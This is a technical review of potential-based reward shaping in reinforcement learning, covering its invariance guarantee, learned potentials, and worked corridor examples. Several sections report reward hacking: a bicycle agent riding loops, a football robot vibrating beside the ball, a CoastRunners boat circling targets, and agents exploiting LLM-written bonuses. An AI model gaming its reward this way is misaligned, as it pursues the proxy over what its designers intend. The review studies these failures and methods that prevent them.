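Papers from 2026 disagree about whether the guarantee covers this case. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* claims it does, citing the 2012 result. In its method, a vision-language model picks which of two images of a robot's workspace is closer to the goal. A second model learns the potential from these choices. The program collects new choices and updates the potential as training continues.

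Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, recommend training the potential first and then freezing it. Their model predicts how much of an answer a language model still has to write, and gives higher values to answers closer to their end. They suggest using these values as a potential for reinforcement learning, but do not test this. The values depend on the policy that writes the answers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that if the model is updated as the policy changes, "the standard invariance guarantee no longer applies directly".

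These positions are partly compatible. The warning refers to the theorem for fixed potentials, while the claim relies on its extension to changing potentials. But the extension also has conditions, and Bahrpeyma concludes in an August 2026 review that the published description of the vision-language method does not establish that the method meets them.

The main difficulty is that the vision-language method, like many reinforcement learning algorithms, stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. The 2012 proof adds up rewards in the order the agent received them, but the vision-language method recomputes the stored shaping rewards after each update to the potential. Bahrpeyma points out that whether the guarantee holds depends on how the method recomputes them.

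If the program updates only the potential of the arrival state and keeps the old value for the departure state, the two no longer cancel. Suppose the corridor's buffer contains all six moves with departure values from the informative potential, and an update replaces the arrival values with those of the random potential. Bumping into the wall now earns 0.9 × 2 − (−3) = 4.8. An agent that trains on these rewards expects a return of 48 from staying at A for ever, but only

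2.1 + 0.9 × 4.7 + 0.81 × 2 = 7.95

from walking to the goal. Both potentials are safe on their own, but this mixture of them is not.

If the program instead recomputes both values with the latest potential, every reward in the buffer has the ordinary shaping form for a fixed potential. This is the most natural reading of the paper's algorithm, which recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated model. Bahrpeyma objects that the learner then faces a sequence of different problems, one for each version of the potential, rather than the single process covered by the 2012 proof. However, the original theorem implies that all these problems have the same optimal policies. Each update therefore changes the correct action values without changing the best action, but it has not been proved that the learner will settle on that action.

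The paper's experiments suggest that an agent can still learn a task when the learned potential is misleading. In one test, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program that always preferred the wrong image, so the learned potential pointed away from the goal. Over 20 runs, the robot still learned to open a door. This supports the claim for that task and algorithm, but it doesn't show that learning remains stable for every way of updating a potential.

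A program could also keep each transition's original pair of potentials. This preserves the cancellation along the original trajectory, but a training batch then mixes rewards from different versions of the potential, so the learner's targets still shift. Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential only between phases of training, and emptying or reweighting the buffer at each update. The review found no controlled comparison of these options. On-policy algorithms learn only from fresh experience, so they avoid the problem of old transitions, but their rewards still change over time.

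The guarantee also depends on what determines the potential. If the potential follows a schedule that the designer fixed in advance, adding time to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. If it depends on the agent's value estimates, the state would have to include those estimates, and Bahrpeyma warns against then claiming invariance for the original MDP. The telescoping sum still holds along each trajectory, wherever the potentials come from, as long as they are paired correctly and the final term vanishes. But the reward for a given move is no longer a fixed function of the states, so the standard proofs that a learner converges do not apply.

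### Potentials that depend on the action

The guarantee also requires the agent to choose actions by the differences between their values, which shaping leaves unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko call such action-selection rules advantage-based. Examples include always choosing the highest-valued action, choosing it except for occasional random moves, and softmax selection, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. The guarantee would not cover, for example, an agent that stops exploring a state once its best action value exceeds 2. That agent would never stop exploring in the unshaped corridor, but with the informative potential it could stop at A and B.

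Sometimes a designer has advice about actions as well as states, such as "at B, go right". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials of this kind in 2003. In the version that looks ahead, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent will take in s'. The sum telescopes as before, but the starting term now includes the first action. The shaped action values are therefore

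Q'(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

The subtracted amount can differ between actions in the same state, so the action with the highest shaped value may no longer be the best one. Suppose the designer wants to encourage moving right at B, and sets Φ(B, right) to 0.3 and all other potentials to 0. The true values at B are 0.9 for moving right and 0.729 for moving left. After shaping they are 0.6 and 0.729, so an agent that chooses the higher value moves left.

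To correct this, the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action, picking the one with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a). At B, this restores the values of 0.9 and 0.729. The agent must use the same rule to choose a' in its updates. At the start of training, when its table is all zeros, the added potential makes it prefer moving right at B, as the designer intended. As it learns, Q' comes to offset the advice. Bahrpeyma also notes that advice about actions is sound only if it influences the agent's choices as well as its rewards. Changing only the reward in this way gives no guarantee, which also matters for attempts to convert arbitrary bonuses into potentials.

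### Risk-sensitive objectives

The theorem concerns agents that maximise expected return. Some agents also care about risk, and may accept a lower average return for fewer bad outcomes. Correct shaping only adds the constant −Φ(s₀) to every return from a given starting state, so it is safe for these agents if adding a constant to all returns never changes their preferences.

Shaping preserves the ranking of policies under several common measures of risk. It changes the median return and the average of the worst 5% of returns by −Φ(s₀) for every policy, and it leaves the variance of the return unchanged. An agent that maximises the mean minus some multiple of the variance will therefore rank policies as before. So will an agent with an exponential utility function, because adding a constant to the return multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number.

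Other utility functions do not have this property. Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its return. It can choose a certain return of 0.5, or a gamble that gives a return of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Either choice ends the episode.

| | Sure payment | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | √0.5 ≈ 0.71 | 0.6 × √1 = 0.6 | Sure payment |
| With Φ(s₀) = −3 | √3.5 ≈ 1.871 | 0.6 × √4 + 0.4 × √3 ≈ 1.893 | Gamble |

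Shaping adds 3 to every outcome, and the square root is closer to a straight line at these higher returns, so the agent is less averse to risk. The shaping is correct, and an agent that maximised its expected return would choose the gamble with or without it. Shaping can also change the choices of an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a target return, unless the designer subtracts Φ(s₀) from the target.

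Measures that compare episodes with different starting states need more care, because the constant differs between those episodes. In the corridor, the optimal policy has a true return of 0.81 from A and 1 from C. Shaping with the informative potential changes these to 3.81 and 2, so episodes from A have the lower true return but the higher shaped return. An agent that trains to improve its worst episodes would therefore concentrate on those from C instead of those from A. Adding Φ(s₀) back to each shaped return corrects this.

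If the objective penalizes the variance of individual rewards, shaping can change the optimal policy even with a single starting state. Shaping changes the reward for each move, and these changes cancel only in the return as a whole.

### Several agents

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. The guarantee then concerns Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent task. Potential-based shaping doesn't change its best policies in that task, so the set of equilibria stays the same. Grześ reports that Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2011 for agents that share a potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi independently proved it for agents with different potentials, and also showed that only potential-based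 shaping gives this guarantee.

A game may have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 experiments include a game in which the first of two agents chooses between a safe route worth 5 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents receive 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate for the reward of 10 in fewer than 10% of runs. With randomly changing potentials, they coordinated more often, even when the potentials favoured the outcome worth −10. They never settled on that outcome, which is not an equilibrium.

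Nonzero terminal potentials can also change a game's equilibria. Grześ considers a similar game that stops after two moves, with a large positive potential on the bad outcome. If the designer does not set this potential to zero when the game stops, deliberately failing to coordinate becomes a new equilibrium.

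## How informative and random potentials affect learning

The theorem compares optimal policies, but a training run stops after a finite number of steps, usually with a policy that is not quite optimal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) says that invariance describes the end result of learning, not its speed, and that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

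Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values for each state s and training it on the true reward alone. The equivalence holds when both learners go through the same sequence of states and actions.

After a move from s to s', Q-learning computes an error, which is the new estimate minus the old entry, and changes the entry by the learning rate times this error. For the shaped learner, the error is

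r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The unshaped learner's entries are Q(s, a) + Φ(s), so its error is

r + γ maxₐ' [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s') is the same for every action, so it can be moved outside the maximum, which shows that the two errors are equal. Both learners therefore change their entries by the same amount, so the difference between the tables remains Φ(s) and the same argument applies to the next move. For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the first move in the corridor is from A to B, with the informative potential. The shaped learner's entry starts at 0, has an error of 1.2 and rises to 0.6. The unshaped learner's entry starts at −3, has an error of 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2 and rises to −2.4.

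The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by an advantage-based rule, such as greedy or softmax selection, because their tables differ by the same amount for every action in a state. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to other algorithms that learn from successive estimates, such as Sarsa. He suggests that designers who use a table initialize it with the potential instead of changing the rewards.

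Shaping is still useful with a neural network, because the network has no separate entries to initialize and training it on one state changes its estimates for others. The equivalence between shaping and setting a table's initial values also fails if the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no initial table can then reproduce the shaped learner, because initial values cannot reflect later changes to the potential.

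### Good and bad guesses in the corridor

Because of the equivalence, we can replace the question about rewards with a simpler one about how good the agent's first guess is. The table compares the true optimal values with three guesses: the informative potential, the random potential, and a rescaled informative potential. To get the rescaled one, we add 4 to the informative potentials of A, B and C and multiply the results by 0.3.

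| State | V\* | Informative | Random | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | −3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | −2 | −1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.9 |

Suppose the agent starts every episode at A, always takes the action with the higher estimate, chooses at random if the estimates are equal, and has a learning rate of 1, so that each new estimate replaces the old one. With the rescaled guess, moving right from A raises the estimate for that action from 0.3 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while bumping into the wall lowers the estimate for that action to 0.27. Either way, the agent then prefers to move right. The same happens at B and C, so the agent makes at most one wrong move in each state. It first reaches G after 5.5 moves on average, compared with 12 for an agent with no guidance, and goes straight there in every later episode.

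The benefit grows with the size of the task. In a corridor with 100 states before the goal, a suitable potential reduces the average number of moves from 10,100 to about 200. The agent's starting values already rise toward the goal, so it doesn't have to wait for information to spread back from there.

The random potential starts the value of B too low and the estimate for the wall too high. Suppose the agent walks straight to G in its first episode. Its estimate for moving right from A drops to 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. In the next episode it prefers the wall, whose estimate starts at 2 and shrinks towards 0, so it always stays above −0.9. The agent therefore stays at the wall until a random exploratory move takes it to B.

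The starting value of C is too high, which causes a different delay. When the agent next reaches C, its estimate for moving right is correct at 1, but its estimate for moving left is still 3. It moves left six times before that estimate falls below 1. The agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action, but an underestimate leads it to avoid the action and miss the experience that would correct the estimate.

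The informative potential also does badly here, even though it ranks the states correctly. All its values are far below the true ones, so whichever action the agent tries first looks better than the untried one. If the agent first bumps into the wall, its estimate for that action rises from −3 to −2.7, so it keeps bumping into the wall. Without exploratory moves, it finds the goal only if all three coin tosses come up "right", which happens one time in eight.

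### Shifting and scaling a potential

Müller and Kudenko study this problem in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If every Q-table entry starts at the same value Q₀, trying a move for the first time raises its entry only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. A useful potential should therefore give rewards above this threshold for progress and for reaching the goal, but not for retreating or staying put. With Q₀ = 0 the threshold is zero, so the informative potential fails because it gives a reward of 0.3 for bumping into the wall. The rescaled potential lowers that reward to −0.03, which is below the threshold.

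Adding a constant k to the potential of every non-terminal state adds (γ − 1)k to the reward for each move between such states. A designer can use this to correct a mismatch with the starting values or with a constant reward per step, which scaling alone cannot do, without changing which of these states have higher potential. However, the scale matters at the goal. If the goal reward is 1, all other rewards are 0 and Q₀ = 0, the potentials must lie between 0 and 1. Adding 4 to the informative potential without scaling it down would give C a potential of 3, and entering G would then give a reward of −2.

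Müller and Kudenko tested shifts of a potential based on the exact distance to the goal in a grid, using Q-learning with γ = 0.95. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, with five runs per setting. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value, even though the potential ranked every state correctly in every run.

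Their potentials grow exponentially towards the goal so that each step closer can earn a positive shaping reward. With positive potentials, this happens only if the new potential is more than 1/γ times the old one. An exponential potential can meet this condition everywhere, but one that rises by equal amounts stops meeting it once its values are large. The same reasoning applies to long corridors.

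Even with the ideal potential, Φ = V\*, an agent needs suitable starting values. In a 25-by-25 grid, agents with this potential and starting values of −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. With this potential, optimal actions earn 0 and all others earn less. Starting values well above 0 force the agent to try every action, and values well below 0 let it settle on a bad one. In the corridor, a starting value between −0.081 and 0 would be best, because the agent could then tell a good action from a bad one after one try.

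Shifting the potentials can also cause problems at the end of an episode. If each step has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.95, the correction lowers all non-terminal potentials by 20. Terminal potentials must stay at zero, so ending an episode anywhere earns about 20 extra reward. In the grid, some runs with the matching shift learned quickly, while others kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time. The optimal policy was unchanged, but the agents that kept returning to that state did not find it within the training budget.

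The same approach worked with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with the unshifted potential and the one that cancelled the step penalty, and it did better with the second. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, shifts in the wrong direction left performance close to zero.

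### What theory promises about speed

Starting values matter even more in large tasks. Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-reaching tasks in which an agent whose values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In deterministic environments, an agent whose values start too high needs only polynomial time, because it lowers its estimate of each action that turns out worse than expected and moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

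*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a rough estimate of V\* can reduce exploration. The designer supplies an estimate U and a factor β such that V\*(s) is never more than βU(s). The algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying rarely used actions, scales this bonus by U, and caps every value estimate at βU. The agent can stop exploring a region once the cap there is too low for the region to beat a known alternative. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good estimate lets it ignore the half without the goal.

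Their bound is on regret, which here means the total return lost during learning, not what it meant earlier. The part that grows with the square root of the number of episodes depends only on the states that the caps fail to rule out. The rest grows only logarithmically. A poor estimate needs a larger β, so it rules out fewer states. But the algorithm never adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, so the bound shows how much knowledge of V\* helps an agent designed to exploit it. An ordinary Q-learner with shaping may gain less.

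### A comparison on a humanoid robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based rewards with direct ones on a simulated robot that learns to run. They started with rewards for following speed and turning commands, plus penalties for wasteful or jerky movement. They then added three terms that rewarded an upright body, a target height and well-aligned legs. At every step, the robot received each term's value in the direct version and the change in that value in the potential-based version.

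Over ten runs of each version, potential-based rewards led to slightly faster learning and a slightly higher return on the original rewards. The larger benefit was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 with neither. Potential-based rewards were also much easier to tune. Varying the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its original value changed the potential-based runs far less, whereas heavily weighted direct rewards made the robot sacrifice the running task.

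The robots without the extra terms ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this helped them avoid falling early in training. Both versions of the terms corrected the gait. Potential-based shaping should leave the optimal policy unchanged, so a natural explanation is that it steered training away from a gait that the original rewards would eventually have discouraged.

However, this did not test the theorem exactly. The learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99, but Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping formula because the correct value made training unstable. By the mismatch formula given earlier, their shaping equals correct shaping plus 0.01Φ(s'), which rewards the potential directly at one hundredth of its strength. This extra reward is small enough that the comparison remains informative, but the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

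### Potentials that software provides

Designers do not always have a useful distance measure, so several recent methods obtain the potential automatically. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. If those estimates start at zero, the potential stays at zero until the agent finds a reward, so the method cannot guide the first search for a goal. It may still help the agent learn from what it finds.

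The researchers tested the method with DQN on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in six. These results overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers tried six non-zero values of η and reported the best one for each game. Their convergence proof covers only values of η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.005 when γ = 0.99, but the Atari tests used values from 0.5 to 10.

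Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that, for a simple algorithm that learns state values, their shaping is equivalent to dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by the same factor. Some of the gain could therefore come from faster updates instead of better guidance. This explanation may not hold for DQN, which works differently, but it makes an unshaped agent with a retuned learning rate the natural comparison.

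Language models can supply knowledge that the agent lacks. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues use GPT-4o to divide a robot task into subtasks and write a program that measures progress. This measure is the potential, and the robot also receives a bonus for success. On two difficult tasks, removing an object from a hole and lifting a peg upright, the method succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%.

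The agent also received a description of its current subtask, so not all of this gain came from shaping. A more direct test kept the descriptions but rewarded the robot for its level of progress rather than its change in progress. The success rate first rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The robot had learned to collect progress rewards without finishing the task.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues cite Wiewiora's equivalence as proof that their method converges efficiently, arguing that a potential gives the agent better starting values. But the equivalence holds for all potentials, including harmful ones, so whether the starting values are better depends on the potential, as the corridor shows.

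A smaller comparison in *SLOPE* (2026) tests shaping separately from a second change to the learning algorithm that gives more weight to high-return outcomes. On two robot tasks, inserting a peg and moving an object, shaping alone greatly improved on the original algorithm and reached higher final performance than the other change alone.

### Potentials that are wrong

The vision-language method described earlier shows how accurate a learned potential has to be. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* checked the model's choices between images against the robot's actual progress. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. On the four tasks in one simulator, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever image that was.

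Shaping still sped up learning on the five tasks where accuracy was above chance. On a button-pressing task, where accuracy was 59%, it even beat a hand-designed dense reward. On the two tasks where accuracy was slightly below chance, it did a little better than no shaping. An earlier method, which adds the learned model's output directly to the reward, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks with above-chance accuracy. The potential-based form seems to limit the damage from wrong labels.

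The experiment with deliberately wrong labels varied the accuracy of the labels on the door-opening task. When accuracy was below 50%, agents at first tended to learn more slowly than unshaped agents, as one would expect from a misleading starting guess. At 60% and above, they learned faster. Yet even agents whose labels were all wrong eventually outperformed the unshaped ones. The paper suggests that any shaping may have made the robot explore more efficiently. This is plausible because many unshaped runs never happened to reach the goal, so steering the robot in almost any direction could help.

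In Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 maze experiment, random potentials slowed learning instead. The maze agents already received a penalty for every step, so they had less need for an additional incentive to explore. Unlike the corridor example, neither experiment used a single random potential that stayed fixed throughout training.

### What the theorem leaves open

If a task has several optimal policies, shaping can influence which one the agent learns. Suppose an agent can move from its start state to X or Y, each one step from a goal worth 1. Both routes have a true return of 0.9. Let the potential be 0.5 at X, −0.5 at Y and 0 elsewhere. A greedy agent that tries X first raises its estimate for that route to 0.45 and has no reason to try Y. If it tries Y first, it lowers its estimate for that route to −0.45 and switches to X. If the potentials of X and Y were swapped, the agent would settle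 on Y.

Both results are optimal, so both are consistent with the theorem. The choice may still matter to the designer if the routes differ in a way the reward doesn't measure, such as noise or wear on a robot's joints. With more exploration, the agent would learn that the routes are equally good, but a greedy agent would then choose between them based on its tie-breaking rule or small errors in its estimates.

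The theorem also covers which actions are best in states the agent never visits, but training provides no evidence about those states. In a table, the entries for such a state keep their starting values. If these are equal, the agent acts at random there, whatever the potential.

Müller and Kudenko point out that a neural network generalizes from visited states to unvisited ones, and that its estimates for unvisited states can change at any time during training. A network trained with potential Φ has to fit Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q\*(s, a). Two networks trained with different potentials could therefore have the same best action in every state they visited but different best actions elsewhere.

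## Bonuses that change the task, and methods for neutralising them

Suppose the designer of the corridor pays the agent 0.5 for every step to the right and charges nothing for stepping back. An agent that walks from A to G then earns

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 ≈ 2.17.

An agent that walks to B and then moves between B and C for ever earns 0.5 for its first move and another 0.5 each time it goes from B to C, which adds up to

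0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.87.

Moving back and forth is now the optimal policy, although it never reaches the goal and has a true return of 0.

No potential could produce this bonus, because the bonus's discounted total differs between trajectories that start at A. The total is 0 for an agent that stays at the wall, 1.36 for one that walks to G, and 2.87 for one that moves between B and C. The last two differ by 1.51, which outweighs the true return of 0.81 for reaching the goal. The bonus also fails the earlier test with two-move loops, since going from B to C and back earns 0.5, but going from B to A and back earns 0.45.

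The designer's bonus lacks a penalty for moving away from the goal. Potentials of 0, 0.56 and 1.17 at A, B and C, with 0 at G, would also add 0.5 for moving from A to B and from B to C. But they would subtract 0.56 for moving from B to A, 0.67 for moving from C to B, and 1.17 for entering G, where the designer wanted to add another 0.5. The walk to G would again return 0.81.

Turning back at C becomes the better choice only when the bonus exceeds about 0.27 times the goal reward, so a smaller bonus would do no harm here.

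### Three documented failures

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, report that a seemingly reasonable shaping reward led the agent to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. As in the corridor example, but in two dimensions, the agent earned a reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so each loop increased its total reward.

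The football robot mentioned earlier is a real case from the 1999 paper. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. With a potential that was higher when it had the ball, the robot would have had the reward subtracted each time it lost contact. Ng, Harada and Russell trace several well-known failures like this to rewards that do not come from a potential.

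The third agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described how the boat circled in one place, hitting the same targets as they reappeared and crashing into things, instead of finishing the race. The game's score was the agent's only reward, not a bonus added to a correct one, and it was a poor substitute for winning. The methods described below could not have helped, because they need the true reward and the bonus as separate signals.

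### Repeated bonuses, milestones and step penalties

All three agents could earn the same bonus any number of times. A designer can prevent this by giving each bonus only once per episode, as a milestone. However, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a milestone can still change which trajectories are best.

Suppose an agent starts at B in the corridor, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 the first time the agent reaches A. Walking straight to G earns 0.9. Going to A first earns 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929, so the agent detours to A before going to G. If the agent could earn the bonus on every visit, moving between B and A forever would earn 0.2 / 0.19 ≈ 1.05, so it would never go to G.

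If the milestone bonuses in an episode total at most M, the policy that is best with them loses at most M of true return, because the bonuses could not make up for a larger loss. If the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, the limit is the total it can collect over its whole future, which may be many times the size of one bonus.

Step penalties instead favour ending the episode sooner, however it ends. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.5 on each of T moves adds up to −5 + 5 × 0.9ᵀ, which becomes more negative as T grows. In the corridor this does no harm, because only G ends the episode. But if the agent can also give up at A, which takes one move and earns no reward, the penalty changes the best choice. Walking to G has a return of 0.81 − 0.5 × 2.71 ≈ −0.55, while giving up has a return of −0.5, so the agent gives up.

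### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions, and Wang and colleagues studied how these functions go wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task description and wrote a Python function that added bonuses to the reward. The function could remember events within an episode, so it could give milestone bonuses as well as repeated ones. An agent then trained on the modified reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In a second version, the agent first trained for 500 episodes, and the language model revised its function up to three times using the results.

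The table shows success rates on four of the nine grid-world tasks, measured over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes and averaged over ten runs. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor also has several subgoals, while LavaGap and FourRooms mainly test navigation.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
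| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Bonuses helped greatly when the task had a sequence of subgoals to reward. On the two navigation tasks, agents did best without any shaping.

The average of 58.3% for DoorKey combines functions that worked with functions that failed. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same function, the standard deviation of their success rates was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points when they kept the training seed fixed and changed the function.

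One of the failed functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, collecting a large total reward but solving the task only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned this bonus on every step of a long episode would collect almost 2, compared with a goal reward of 1. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was misunderstanding the program's interface, such as using the wrong number for an action.

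The revision procedure flagged flooding when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This rule gave false alarms on two simulated running tasks that had no success criterion. Their recorded success rate was always zero, so the language model received a warning in every round and removed bonuses that were working. The loop test from the corridor avoids this problem because it checks the reward function instead of the agent's results, but it also rejects bonuses that happen to be harmless in the task at hand.

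It is also unclear how much the revisions contributed. Only the revising model received a list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison that gave both versions the list and a full description of the interface. With Haiku, revision raised success on DoorKey from 79.2% to 94.6% but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 52.1% to 46.5%. Across three language models and these two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the original gain may have come from warning the model about bad bonuses in advance.

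### Reward formulas for planning

Planning problems make it easier to see how reward formulas rank trajectories, because a state's score can simply be defined as the number of subgoals it satisfies. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) start from the usual preference in planning, which ranks trajectories by the highest score they reach at any point and breaks ties in favour of the shorter one. They trained PPO agents with eight reward formulas and tested a ninth method that learns directly from comparisons between trajectories. The problems came from nine domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, with three runs per method.

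The second column below gives the total reward for a trajectory without discounting. The third gives the share of problems solved, averaged over the domains.

| Reward | Total over a trajectory | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Final score, plus potential-based shaping | Final score minus the starting potential, if the last potential is zero | 41.6% |
| Final score | Final score | 40.4% |
| Change in score at each step | Final score minus starting score | 39.5% |
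| Final score, minus a cost per step | Final score minus the cost of all steps | 39.1% |
| Change in score, plus a shrinking time term | Final score minus starting score, with a small preference for fewer steps | 38.9% |
| Change in score, minus a cost per step | Final score minus starting score and the cost of all steps | 38.6% |
| Improvement on the best score so far | Best score minus starting score | 32.6% |
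| Change in score divided by current score | Depends on the route | 28.1% |

The ninth method solved 23.5%, which Shuhailo and colleagues attribute mainly to a shortage of training trajectories.

Rewarding each change in score gives the same total as rewarding the final score, apart from a constant, which helps explain why the two did about equally well. A penalty per step favours shorter solutions, but it can also reverse the main preference. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a trajectory that achieves one more subgoal ranks lower if it takes more than 100 extra steps.

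Dividing by the current score brings back the fault seen in the corridor. Raising the score from 1 to 2 earns 1, while letting it fall back to 1 loses only 0.5. An agent therefore gains 0.5 each time it achieves this subgoal and then undoes it. Shuhailo and colleagues did not test whether their agents exploited this loophole, but the loophole is a good reason to avoid the formula.

Potential-based shaping solved the most problems, though often with much longer solutions. Without discounting, a reward for the final score favours neither short nor long solutions, and correct shaping does not change that. The shrinking time term was designed to produce the planners' preferred order, but it did no better than simpler formulas. The top six were within three percentage points of each other over only three runs, so the experiment gives little reason to choose between them.

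### Converting a bonus into a potential

A designer who already has a useful bonus may not know how to express it as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does this for any bounded bonus that depends on the state and action. It learns a potential Φ(s, a) during training, so the potential depends on state, action and time. After each move, the algorithm updates the potential with learning rate β:

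Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−bonus + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)].

The agent then receives the shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where Φ(s', a') comes from the latest potential and Φ(s, a) from the earlier one. Once the potential settles, the term in square brackets averages zero, so the shaping reward equals the original bonus on average. The agent therefore seems to get both the designer's bonus and the guarantee.

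This cannot be true, because a reward that equals the bonus must favour the same policies as the bonus. If the potential depends on the action, the agent has to add it back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent need only add back the initial potential, so setting that to zero would make the correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, showed in 2020 that the agent must add back the current potential.

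Suppose that, in the corridor with its bonus of 0.5, the agent has learned to move back and forth between B and C, and the potential has converged. The potential is minus the total bonus that the agent can expect, so at C it is −2.37 for moving left and −0.5 for moving right. The shaped action values are 2.37 for left and 1.5 for right, so the agent keeps turning back. Adding the current potential gives 0 for left and 1 for right, which are the correct values for an agent that behaves this way, and the agent goes to the goal.

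The 2015 experiments used only good advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down in a grid whose goal was in the bottom right corner. Behboudian and colleagues repeated them and also found faster learning. They then tried a four-cell grid with a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with the 2015 method failed to converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration. Agents that added back the current potential converged to it.

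The corrected method guarantees the right optimal policy, but it removes the benefit of good advice. In the same small grid, agents given a bonus for moving towards the goal learned more slowly than agents given no bonus. The potential for an advised action keeps falling during training. If the agent's value estimate reflects an earlier potential of −0.3 but the current potential is −0.5, the correction makes that action look 0.2 worse than it is.

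### Fading the bonus out

Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its action values from the true reward alone and learns Φ separately, by the update above. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − wΦ(s, a),

where the weight w starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches 0. Since −Φ is the expected total of future bonuses, the agent behaves as if the bonus were w times its original size. In the corridor, the bonus of 0.5 stops misleading the agent once w falls below about 0.54, when the effective bonus is 0.27.

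After w reaches 0, the agent acts on the true reward alone. It converges to an optimal policy if its learning algorithm would do so without shaping and enough training time remains. In the small grid, PIES agents found the shortest route whether the advice was good or bad. They also learned faster than unshaped agents on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, where the advice was good.

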